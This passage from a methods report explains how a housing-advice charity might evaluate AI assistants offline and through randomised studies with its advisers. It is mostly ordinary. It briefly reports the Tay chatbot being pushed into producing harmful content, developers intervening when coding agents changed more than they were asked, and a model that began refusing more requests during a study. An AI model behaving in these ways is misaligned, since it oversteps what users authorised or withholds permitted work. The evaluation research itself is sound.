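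The longer preprint, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), shows the comparison's other weaknesses more clearly. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 800 finished. ChatGPT users were told to switch memory on, which would exaggerate the effect for anyone who normally keeps it off. A chat app may also add its own hidden instructions or the user's location to the prompt, so stored history may not explain the whole difference.

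Wang, Ho and Koyejo recommend adding artificial users to benchmarks and want AI companies to give researchers anonymised or synthetic profiles that resemble those of real users. The charity has two simpler options, neither of which requires an adviser to work on a case. It can switch memory off for everyone, or run its 200 old enquiries through several advisers' accounts and compare the replies.

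### One message or several

Researchers have tested the effect of missing and changing information by giving a model the same task all at once or over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one of the instructions, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. The split version begins with the question of how long Jay needs to get ready, and the other facts follow one at a time. A model that answers before it receives the fact about melting will give three hours and then have to revise its answer.

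Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each instruction ten times in each condition. Models kept 95% of the score they got with the original instruction when all the pieces were listed in one message, so splitting the instruction lost little information. They kept only about 61% when the pieces were spread over a conversation.

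To find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent, Laban and colleagues compared the good and bad runs of each instruction. They defined aptitude, A, as the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability, U, as the distance from there down to the 10th percentile:

U = P₉₀ − P₁₀

Over several turns, aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but whether they succeeded varied greatly between runs. They tended to guess missing details, answer too early and then build on the wrong answer.

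These models are now old, but experiments from 2026 show the same problem in newer ones. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turned existing benchmark items into seven-turn conversations in which the user reveals details, revises them and switches from a related task to the original one. Each conversation ends with the original request, so the original answer key still works. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split up 414 tasks in much the same way as the 2025 study. The table gives the percentage of tasks done correctly, with the GPT 5.5 rows from Tack and colleagues and the GPT-5.6 Luna rows from Chen and colleagues.

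| Model | Task | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | School maths | 99 | 80.5 |
| GPT 5.5 | Database queries | 80 | 71 |
| GPT 5.5 | Searching for information | 65 | 57 |
| GPT 5.5 | Fixing software | 86 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | School maths | 95 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Writing code | 96 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Database queries | 94 | 43 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Calling software tools | 87 | 41 |

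The loss is small for code. GPT 5.5 dropped six points on software, which is three tasks out of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost one task. Some other models in that test scored zero over several turns. Tack and colleagues found that agents such as GPT 5.1 ran out of tool calls, so those zeros partly reflect the limit the researchers set.

The two experiments gave very different results for database queries. Five of the eight models tested by Chen and colleagues, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 42 or 43% on them over several turns. Such similar scores from different models suggest that the way the researchers split or marked these tasks held the scores down. If so, the average drop across all eight models and four kinds of task, from 92% to 55%, is also inflated.

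Chen and colleagues' comparison of different conversations is more informative than the overall drop. When the user proposed a change and then rejected it, the right answer stayed the same, but accuracy was 8 points lower than without the proposal. Extra discussion with no proposal lowered accuracy by 4 points, so about half of the loss may come from the longer conversation. An adviser could cause the same kind of error by wondering aloud whether a tenancy has ended and then deciding that it hasn't.

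Losing track of the request is only part of the problem. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), models given a correct statement of what the user finally wanted still did worse than when they received the task in a single message. A model's earlier replies can also hurt its performance. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) replaced those replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.22 for tool calls but fell by 0.13 for code, where earlier drafts are presumably useful.

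For the charity, the most relevant finding is that the model with the highest score on single messages may not be the best one in a conversation. Of the five models in that experiment, Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score dropped the least over several turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that look up documents before answering, as an assistant built on the charity's handbook would. The search method that worked best on complete questions also had the largest drop in performance when the question arrived in pieces.

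The users in these conversations were simulated. A real adviser who saw the answer "three hours" might point out that it ignored the melting, which would rescue the task, or might accept it and hang up. Laban and colleagues think their simulation understates the real loss because the simulated user always supplies every fact in the end. But that user also never corrects a mistake, which tends to overstate the loss. The experiments are good evidence that models have this weakness, but only weak evidence of how much it affects real users.

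### Writing the context into the benchmark

If context matters, the charity could include it in the test without involving people. The conversations by Tack and colleagues do this and are marked automatically. The charity could likewise turn its old enquiries into conversations in which facts arrive late or change.

An offline test works only if it includes the right context. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had a model answer the last message of 180 real conversations in three ways: with the whole conversation, without the earlier messages, and with a summary of up to 160 words. Another model judged whether the answers differed enough from those based on the whole conversation to change what the user would do. Without the earlier messages, 45% did (95% interval 34 to 56%). With the summary, the answers were as satisfactory on average as those based on the whole conversation,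 but 31% still differed enough to change what the user would do.

Some of those differences are probably due to chance, because the model wrote only one answer in each condition, and its answers can vary even when the conversation is the same. The study also left out high-stakes legal, medical and financial requests, and much of the charity's work is legal. Still, it suggests that a written summary of a case is good enough for comparing average quality, but not for predicting the answer a particular adviser will get. Recording a few dozen real enquiries, with permission, would give the charity better material than invented context.

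Even a perfect script ends when the model replies, so the charity can't use it to find out whether an adviser will believe a wrong deadline or ignore a correct one. A tester could add a rule, such as "the adviser accepts any answer that cites a law", but the rule would be an assumption about how advisers behave, which a study with people would measure.

### Agents that work alone

Another objection is that interaction is disappearing. *SWE-chat* (April 2026) cites reports that agents succeed at half of the coding tasks that take people 12 hours, and the 12-hour figure has risen since. If an agent can take a request and return finished work, there is less conversation to evaluate.

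An evaluation doesn't need people during the task if the request is complete and a program can check the result. But in practice, people still have to specify the work, steer it and decide whether to accept it, and most of the evidence on how they do this comes from software development.

People often work out what they want as they go. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified tasks fully at the start and refined their requests along the way. How they phrase their requests may matter less than it used to. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the same final requirements either directly or through a history of additions, replacements and cancellations. Average success was almost identical, at 78.8% and 78.7%. Of 100 cases in which an agent succeeded with the direct request, 35 failed with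 at least one of four equivalent histories. Chance could explain a rate this high, because an agent with a 10% chance of failing any given run would fail at least one of four runs 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34).

In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Experience seems to change how people supervise more than whether they do. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, Anthropic found that experienced users more often let its coding agent act without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often.

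Accepting the work also takes effort. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers checking a result in several ways, sending corrections or fixing it themselves, and checking again until they are satisfied. Another analysis, cited in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version. People also throw away working drafts, so the other 56% is not a failure rate, but it does show that people don't accept everything an agent finishes.

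As agents improve, evaluators can therefore spend less effort on the conversation and more on the initial request, the interruptions and the final check. That check may be harder in housing advice than in software, where developers can run automatic tests. If an agent read a tenant's file and drafted a complete reply to the landlord, the adviser might look at the draft only once before sending it.

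### A decision procedure

Testing for dangerous behaviour should start offline, even if the task also needs a study with people. A tester can send a model thousands of risky requests without anyone acting on the replies. A study with people is also a poor way to find rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, a study of 300 conversations has a 74% chance of missing it (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). If the study does catch it, a participant may already have acted on the advice.

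These offline tests should include long and hostile conversations. Wang, Ho and Koyejo give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing explicit and harmful content within hours of its release on Twitter in 2016. They argue that its evaluation had not accounted for how users would change its behaviour. Failing such a test is reason enough to stop, and a system that passes is ready only for a supervised trial.

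The rest of the decision follows from the four sources of dependence:

1. **Test for serious harm offline.** Fix or reject a model that fails before anyone relies on it.
2. **State the claim.** Offline evaluation is enough for a claim about the model alone, such as "it copies dates correctly from scanned notices". A claim that people will work better or faster needs people.
3. **Compare the test inputs with real ones.** Offline evaluation can suffice if software supplies complete inputs, or if records of real use show which gaps, changes and stored history to reproduce. If nobody knows what users will type, watch some of them first.
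4. **Ask who catches the errors.** Offline evaluation can suffice if a program checks every output, or if mistakes are cheap and easy to undo. Bring in people if the result depends on users spotting wrong answers and trusting right ones.
5. **Ask whether the result could change the decision.** If one model is far behind, drop it without a study. If two are close, people's behaviour could erase or reverse the difference.

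Suppose the charity wants a model to sort incoming emails by topic. The emails arrive complete, no adviser rewrites them, and staff can easily move a misfiled one. Offline evaluation on old emails is enough, provided the charity also checks that urgent eviction cases aren't left until last.

The telephone assistant is different because advisers choose what to type while the tenant is still explaining, the facts change during the call, and the adviser has to notice a wrong answer before passing it on. The charity should first write cases in which bad advice could cost someone their home, including some where the crucial fact arrives late, and run them many times on both models. If both models pass and score about the same on the old enquiries, the charity needs to test them with advisers to choose between them. If only one passes, the charity still needs to test it with advisers to find out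 whether it is better than the handbook.

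## Setting up the system, tasks, participants and control group

Suppose the charity tests both models with its advisers. Before anyone writes a case, the charity must decide which difference it wants to measure, because that determines who must take part and what each group may use.

### Choosing the comparison

A study with people can measure three differences. In each, Y stands for the share of cases answered correctly.

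- **Model A against model B:** Y(people with A) − Y(people with B). This helps a buyer choose between two products.
- **People with AI against people without:** Y(people with A) − Y(people alone). This shows whether the product is worth having at all.
- **People with AI against AI alone:** Y(people with A) − Y(A alone). This shows whether the person adds anything to the model.

ChatBench recorded enough data to calculate all three, and they often differ. The table gives them in percentage points, for people who used the chatbot from the start and for models answering in free text.

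| Group | Against people with the other model | Against people alone | Against the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with GPT-4o, physics | +17 | +29 | −13 |
| People with GPT-4o, high-school maths | +8 | +29 | −15 |
| People with Llama, moral scenarios | −7 | −7 | +23 |

GPT-4o helped people a great deal in physics, but it scored higher without them. A supplier could truthfully advertise Llama's 23 points on moral scenarios, even though Llama's users did no better than people with no chatbot.

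METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared two models in its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which makes recruitment easier, but the pilot didn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

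The measured benefit of AI also depends on whom its users are compared with, and when. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied 573 consultants doing data science tasks outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT and some training in it outscored the control group on three tasks, but did not match expert data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than the control group.

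Because the charity has to decide whether to buy a model and which one to choose, it needs to compare advisers using each assistant with advisers using neither. It can skip the comparison with the models alone because it does not plan to let a model advise tenants unsupervised.

### Fixing the system

Participants use a whole product, so the charity needs to fix and record the model's exact version, the hidden instructions that tell it how to behave, the documents it can search, whether it remembers earlier conversations, and the screen participants see. If one assistant could search the handbook and the other couldn't, the charity would be comparing two products and would learn little about the models behind them, which is acceptable only if those are the products on sale.

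Training is also part of the product being tested. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) describes a trial in which every participant had the same three tasks in Figma, a design program. The only stated difference between the groups was access to Figma Make, which generates designs from written prompts, but the AI group also got five minutes to read a primer on it. In the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the group with AI models received training in using them. Both trials therefore measure the combined effect of AI and an introduction to it. If the charity plans to train its advisers before launch, the study should include that training. Otherwise, the charity should give advisers no more help during the study than they would normally get at work.

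A system can also break during a study. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared interviews led by an AI with interviews led by people. On the first day, the AI interviewer repeated questions and once produced long, irrelevant passages. The researchers discarded that day's four AI-led interviews, kept the four human-led ones and revised the system, which left 41 interviews from 45 randomised participants. Because AI-led and human-led interviews ran in the same time slots, the researchers could check their results by comparing only interviews from the same day. Their conclusions held in that check and when they excluded the first day entirely. However, the AI results come from the repaired interviewer, and a buyer might also want to know about the first day. It is better to find such faults in a pilot.

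### Choosing tasks and people

Fixed tasks give everyone the same work and are easier to mark. Tasks from participants' own jobs are more realistic, but they vary in difficulty, and participants can choose which ones to submit, which is a serious problem in trials with software developers. The Figma trial used a social media app for all its tasks because people from any industry would be familiar with one, and it showed participants a picture of the design to reproduce. This made results comparable, but it also meant participants didn't have to decide what to design.

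A null result on a narrow set of tasks doesn't show that the system has no effect on other tasks. In interviews for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one person who runs human uplift studies pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to causing harm doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes. Likewise, an assistant that doesn't help with deposit disputes might still help with evictions.

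Task difficulty also matters. In ChatBench's pilots, college mathematics was too hard for most participants, who tended to accept the model's first answer without much discussion. Chang and colleagues therefore put only two college questions in each batch of twelve, which suited a study of conversation. The charity should be more careful about dropping hard cases, because it needs to know whether advisers accept whatever the assistant tells them about difficult law.

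The best participants are the people who will use the system, but they may be expensive or impossible to recruit. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers who study misuse can't recruit real attackers and have to use students or professionals, whose motives differ. The charity can recruit the people it wants to study, who are its own thirty advisers. Its main risk is that only the AI enthusiasts will volunteer, so it should run the study during paid hours and ask all the advisers to take part.

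Participants also need a reason to make an effort. Chang and colleagues paid each participant $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. In their pilots, scores were about 3 points higher with the bonus, and there was no sign that participants were cheating to earn it.

Skill with AI can change the result as much as skill at the job. One interviewee expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning. Another distinguished how well people use AI now from how well they will use it after years of practice, and complained that studies often fail to separate the two. A one-afternoon study measures the effect of AI only at the advisers' current level of skill with it.

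### One condition or several

Each participant can work in one condition or in several. If an adviser handles some cases with the assistant and others without it, the charity can compare her work in the two conditions, so differences in ability between advisers affect the result much less. The risk is carry-over, where her work in one condition changes how she works in the next. She might learn a rule from the assistant and use it in a handbook case, or get out of the habit of looking things up.

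Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects that carry-over can mix together. Suppose that by her fiftieth case an adviser would get:

- 70% right if she had never had the assistant;
- 80% right if she were using it for the first time;
- 74% right if she had used it on every case;
- 66% right if she had always had it and then lost it.

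| Effect | Comparison | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Always had it, against never had it | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Immediate (δ) | First use, against never had it | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Always had it, against first use | 74 − 80 = −6 |
| Skilling (λ) | Just lost it, against never had it | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (τ = δ + Δ). Here the assistant still helps, but less than it did at first, because advisers have stopped checking it. A study that measured only the global effect would make the assistant look mediocre, even though the charity might recover most of the lost benefit by getting advisers to check it again.

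Some trials randomise each case separately, so the same person has the assistant for some cases and not for others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give a biased estimate of the global effect, which is the effect of having the assistant on every case rather than on none. Suppose our adviser got 77% right on her assisted cases and 68% on the others. The study would report a gain of 9 points, even if giving her the assistant on every case would produce a gain of only 4. Of the 274 randomised trials in their review, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

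They propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which lets researchers estimate all four effects. Some people always have the tool, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some stop at different times. Their mathematics covers tools that give a single recommendation on a yes-or-no decision. It doesn't cover chatbots, though people can adapt to a chatbot in the same ways. Thirty advisers are too few to fill all those groups, but the charity can still limit carry-over by choosing the order of the conditions.

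### Answering first or going straight to the AI

Small design choices can change how people behave, even within one condition. Chang and colleagues suspected that committing to an answer before opening the chat would change how people used the chat, so ChatBench had both an answer-first and a direct-to-AI condition.

People using GPT-4o averaged about 75% whether they went straight to the chatbot or answered first. People using Llama averaged about 67% when they went straight to the chatbot and 70% when they answered first, so the gap between the two models was smaller in the answer-first condition. Someone who has already worked out an answer may find it easier to spot a weak model's mistakes. But the 3-point rise is only about one standard error, so it could also be due to chance.

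On elementary mathematics, whether Llama appeared to help depended on whether people answered the question themselves before using it. Those who answered first did clearly better than people working alone (90% against 81%), but those who went straight to Llama did not (86%).

Advisers on the phone with a tenant won't write down their own answer before consulting the assistant, so the charity should let them consult it straight away. If the charity is interested in having advisers form a view first, it could test that as a separate way of working.

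### What practitioners find difficult

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 practitioners and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of which were randomised trials comparing access to a language model with a control condition. Six studies were mainly about biology or biological risk. Three were unlikely ever to be published, so the interviews include experience that published papers leave out. The researchers sorted the responses into nine challenges and nine solutions, and judged how far each challenge is specific to language models. The table pairs each challenge with its main solutions.

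| Challenge | Peculiar to language models? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only part of the real problem | Slightly | Shared libraries of standard tasks |
| Choosing a meaningful control condition | Partly | Agreed conventions for choosing and describing controls |
| Recruiting the right people | Slightly | Natural experiments when companies release products in phases; AI agents to help pilot a study |
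| Participants' AI skill varies and keeps changing | Partly | Screening, training, or grouping people by skill |
| The AI system changes during the study | Yes | Fixed versions that providers keep available |
| Participants influence each other or break the rules | Partly | Restricted devices, separate schedules, monitoring |
| Participants' expectations affect results | Partly | Statistical analysis afterwards |
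| Secrecy limits what researchers report | Slightly | Advisory boards, and fuller reports for approved readers |
| Results may not apply to later models or users | Slightly | Several of the above, especially standard tasks and clear baselines |

The study didn't test whether the proposed solutions work. The sample was also skewed, with 14 of the 16 interviewees working at American institutions and only one at an AI company. But the interviewees had run into these problems in their own studies, which is good evidence that the problems are real.

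### Models that change during the study

Paskov and colleagues consider the changing system to be the challenge native to language models. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a provider can alter a model, its safety filters or its hidden instructions without telling anyone. One interviewee's team planned a study around models that could run code and install tools. The same model then began refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

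If the AI system changes during a study for only some of the participants working at the same time, they no longer all receive the same treatment. If it changes for everyone at once, the comparison between groups can still be valid, but the result describes a product that changed over several weeks. In the written biology study by Zhang and colleagues, the AI group gained access to Claude Opus 4 once Anthropic released it, so later participants had a stronger set of models than earlier ones.

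The charity can run every condition in every session so that the effects of an update, a new law or a busy month don't look like a difference between models, as they would if it tested model A in March and model B in April. It can also ask for a fixed version of each model and put the same ten questions to each one every morning. A sudden change in the answers could mean that the model has changed, though answers vary a little anyway.

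### Control groups that already use AI

A control group always has some technology, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees observed, so uplift is always relative to the technology that group has. Programmers, for example, had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. Ordinary work used to be done without AI, but search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and many people have a chatbot on their phone.

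Researchers can try to prevent the control group from using AI. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. Hong and colleagues went further and gave participants laptops and phones with firewalls that blocked every AI tool the researchers knew of. Their control group could read forums and social media but not post, and couldn't use email or messaging apps. These controls suit safety studies of what AI adds to internet access, but they don't reflect office conditions well, and some people won't accept them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that developers increasingly declined to join a trial because they didn't want to work without AI.

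The alternative is to let the control group carry on as usual. In *EEF launches three landmark studies…*, the Education Endowment Foundation announced school trials for 2027 that include both kinds of control group. One trial will compare two modes of a chatbot against revision without AI. Another will compare a guided chatbot with pupils' usual maths homework support. That support may well include AI, since two-thirds of 13- to 18-year-olds in one survey used it for literacy and learning. The second trial can therefore show whether the guided chatbot improves on what pupils do now, but not how using AI compares with using none.

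A buyer should have the control group work the way its staff work now. The charity should first ask its advisers, anonymously, what they use for casework. If nobody uses a chatbot, the handbook and the usual legal websites are a fair control. If twenty of the thirty advisers do, a control group with only the handbook would not reflect how most of them work.

Participants may break the study's rules. Paskov and colleagues use "contamination" for a control participant getting hold of the forbidden AI, and "spillover" for knowledge passing from one group to the other, for instance over lunch. One interviewee expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where a patient in the control group probably can't get the drug. Bonuses give the control group a reason to cheat. Interviewees suggested locked devices, separate schedules and an "amnesty" after the study, when people can admit to cheating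 without losing anything.

### Blinding

In a drug trial, patients often don't know whether they have the drug or a placebo, but people in an AI study know whether they are using a chatbot. Those with AI may try harder because it is new, and those without may give up or work harder to show they don't need it. Paskov and colleagues pair this problem with only one of the nine solutions, statistical analysis afterwards, which can't remove the problem.

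Whether a study needs to remove the influence of enthusiasm depends on its claim. Enthusiasm distorts the results if a researcher wants to know what the model can do, but it's part of the effect if the charity wants to know what happens when it gives advisers an assistant. Enthusiasm may fade after a month, though, which is a problem for the charity.

Blinding is more practical when people compare two models. ChatBench participants saw only an unnamed "AI Chatbot", and the charity can likewise show both assistants in the same interface. The people who mark the answers should not know which condition each answer came from.

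### Five principles and 33 guidelines

Researchers who run these trials have had no common standard. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes one, with 33 guidelines resting on five principles. Four are types of validity from an established framework for experiments, and the fifth comes from the open-science movement:

- **Construct validity:** does the measure capture what the researchers say it does? Longer letters to landlords aren't necessarily better ones.
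- **Internal validity:** did the AI cause the difference? It may not have if the keenest advisers chose to use it.
- **External validity:** to which people, tasks and systems does the result apply? A result from volunteers handling repairs may not hold for solicitors handling evictions.
- **Statistical conclusion validity:** is there really an effect, how large is it, and how certain is the estimate?
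- **Transparency, repeatability and verification:** can other people see what the researchers did, check it and get the same result?

Strength in one part of a study's design doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, even a flawless randomised trial would not show whether tenants get correct advice if it measured only the length of letters.

Many of the guidelines concern reporting, but a few would change the design of the charity's study. One is to give both groups the same screen, with the AI features switched off for the control group. Otherwise, if the new screen also made the handbook easier to search, advisers might improve for that reason alone, and the charity would wrongly credit the AI.

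Researchers can also measure participants' expertise and AI skill before assigning them to groups, then randomise within sets of similar people. With only thirty advisers, chance could easily put most of the experienced ones in the same group.

The guidelines also recommend tracking what people actually use while comparing them, in the main analysis, by the condition they were assigned to. This sits awkwardly with a suggestion from Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, to remove control participants who used AI. The guidelines have the better case. The advisers who reach for a forbidden chatbot may be the ones who are struggling, and removing them would make the control group look stronger than it is. A second analysis can estimate the effect of use:

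effect of use = difference between assigned groups / (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

If 90% of the AI group and 20% of the control group used AI, and the groups differed by 7 points, the estimated effect of using AI would be 7 / (0.9 − 0.2) = 10 points. This assumes that group assignment affects results only through AI use, and that the chatbots on people's phones are as good as the one being tested.

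The most expensive guideline to follow sets the threshold for a new claim at p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the study needs (2.81 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.7 times as many people, or about 70% more. The stricter threshold makes sense for a study that could influence national policy. A charity choosing between two subscriptions can accept weaker evidence because it can cancel the one it chooses.

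No one has yet shown that following the guidelines improves research, and the paper acknowledges that some teams will struggle to meet them all. But its template for stating a result is useful to anyone. A claim like "AI makes advisers 10% better" leaves out nearly all of what the template includes, which is the people, the task, what each group was given, the size of the effect with its uncertainty interval, and the time period.

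### A protocol for the charity

Splitting the charity's thirty advisers into three groups would leave only ten in each, so it is better for every adviser to work in all three conditions (assistant A, assistant B and neither assistant). The conditions can come in six orders. The charity sorts the advisers into five blocks of six with similar experience and AI skill, then randomly assigns each adviser in a block a different order. Everyone works through the same three sets of cases in the same sequence, so ten advisers complete each set in each condition. This prevents an easy set from favouring one condition.

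| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Questions | Which assistant leads to more correct advice, and does either improve on present practice? |
| Conditions | Assistant A; assistant B; the handbook and usual legal websites, without AI |
| System | Fixed versions, identical instructions and handbook search, memory off, same screen with the chat box removed for the control |
| Tasks | Three sets of four new telephone cases, with different topics in each set and the usual mix of difficulty |
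| Callers | Volunteers play tenants from a fact sheet, reveal some facts only when asked, and don't know the condition |
| Participants | All thirty advisers, in paid hours, with a promise that managers won't see individual scores |
| Before assignment | A short survey of experience and AI use, and two practice cases without AI |
| Training | Ten minutes on the assistants and ten on the handbook, for everyone |
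| Pilot | Two former advisers try everything, and the charity then freezes the system and the cases |
| Contamination | Phones in a drawer, AI sites blocked, all sessions within two days, no discussing cases, and an amnesty at the end |
| Marking | A solicitor marks the advice on a standard form, in random order, without seeing the condition |
| Main result | Share of cases with correct and safe advice |
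| Analysis | Compare by assigned condition and keep everyone in; repeat with the first set only, which carry-over from another condition cannot affect |
| If a system fails | Record it, finish the session, and report results with and without the affected cases |
| Decision rule, written in advance | Buy the better assistant if it beats the control by at least 5 points and produces no more dangerous advice; if the assistants are within 3 points of each other, choose the cheaper |
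| Claim | "Among our thirty advisers, on twelve prepared phone cases over two days, assistant A changed the share of correct advice by X points (95% interval Y to Z) compared with the handbook and usual websites." |

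## Choosing what to measure and whose judgement to use

The charity's protocol names one main result, the share of cases with correct and safe advice. From the same calls, the charity will also have the length of each call, a log of every message, the advisers' opinions of the assistants and the opinions of anyone who reads the record. Ranking the assistants by different measures can give different results, so the charity needs to know what each measure can show before using one to choose an assistant.

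### Correctness of the final result

For the charity, a solicitor judges correctness by marking what the adviser told the caller. What the assistant wrote matters less, because the adviser may have misread it or rightly ignored it. Marking the advice is the measure closest to what tenants need, but it counts a wrong office address and a missed eviction deadline as one error each unless the marking form separates them. A tenant may also be given a correct answer but misunderstand it or still lose her home.

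Marking is slow and expensive, so evaluators often ask whether people seemed satisfied instead. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested that shortcut on AI customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. Language models played the customers, and mostly automatic checks established whether the agent had done what the task required. Three people who didn't know these results read 150 of the conversations and rated the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 7. Of the conversations they rated 5 or higher, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a high rating did not predict success. Ratings of clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness to return were no better at predicting success. Among the conversations with agents that the researchers had deliberately weakened, the one rated highest (4.6) stopped in the middle of the task.

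The panel was guessing at the feelings of simulated customers. A real customer might notice that the refund never arrived. The study suggests that a reader can't judge success from a pleasant conversation, but it is weaker evidence that real customers can't.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what the judge can see. In a larger set of these conversations, 40% had failed. When a language model judged them with access to the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database, 20% of the conversations it approved had failed. When it saw only the conversation, 33% of those it approved had failed. The charity's solicitor therefore needs each caller's full fact sheet. Without it, a transcript might look fine even if the adviser never asked when the tenancy began.

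### Time

The charity should time the calls itself, because people's expectations of how much time AI saves can be badly wrong. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks took less than five minutes each, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. In the second experiment, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI. Another sample of 1,001, including some of the same people, did the tasks either alone or with GPT-4o, assigned at random.

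| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Working with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided times well but expected the work with AI to take half as long as it actually did. The measured time saving could be due to chance (p = 0.07). On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI were 10 seconds slower than those without it. They spent more time writing prompts (49 seconds on average) than dealing with the replies (38 seconds).

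Despite these results, a chatbot could still save time on a twenty-minute housing enquiry. The results compare the averages of two samples, so they don't show how wrong any one person was. But a little experience with AI didn't correct the error. In the third experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI were less likely than those who had worked alone to agree that the next tasks were faster without it. They also chose AI for 44.5% of those tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Experienced software developers have also misjudged their own speed with AI.

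Effort needs its own measure, separate from time. In the second experiment, people with AI rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, and people without it at 2.36. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), which reports on 1,237 people, likewise found that AI reduced perceived effort without changing completion times. An adviser on her eighth call of the day might value the reduced effort, but the charity couldn't count it as time saved.

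A short call may also mean that the adviser accepted the first answer she saw, so time is only meaningful alongside correctness. Yu and colleagues removed wrong and careless answers before comparing times, which did little harm because they removed less than 5% in either group. If a third of the charity's cases went wrong, dropping them could leave mostly easy cases in one condition and a fuller mix in another. The charity should time every case and report the errors next to the times.

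### Counts of messages and edits

Logs of messages and edits are very easy to collect and show how people worked, but they are less useful for deciding which system is better. In one of the tasks studied by Lee and colleagues, people corrected summaries written by four models. The researchers measured edit distance, the number of words a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original summary into the corrected one. Summaries by TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3, needed the fewest changes, about 12 words each, and users rated that model the most helpful. Summaries by the smaller TextBabbage needed the most, about 16.

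Outside evaluators who read the unedited summaries came to a different conclusion, judging 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the original document but only 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage had copied much longer stretches of the documents, which probably kept its summaries accurate but may have made them worse starting points for an editor.

Counts are most useful for explaining a result. If advisers make more mistakes with assistant A, the log can show whether they left out facts, received wrong answers or overruled correct ones. The charity would fix each of those problems differently.

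### Users' ratings of the help they received

People who have used a system know things about it that logs don't record, but they often misjudge how much it helped. Lee and colleagues had 350 paid participants each work on crosswords with one of four models for at least half an hour. The table shows the averages over five puzzles.

| Model | Users' rating of helpfulness (1 to 5) | Letters filled in correctly |
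|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 63% |
| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 47% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 56% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 55% |

Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful on every puzzle, but with it they filled in significantly more letters correctly on only one of the five and did significantly worse on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident errors misled people. For instance, when someone asked which vice president had resigned, TextDavinci named Richard Nixon.

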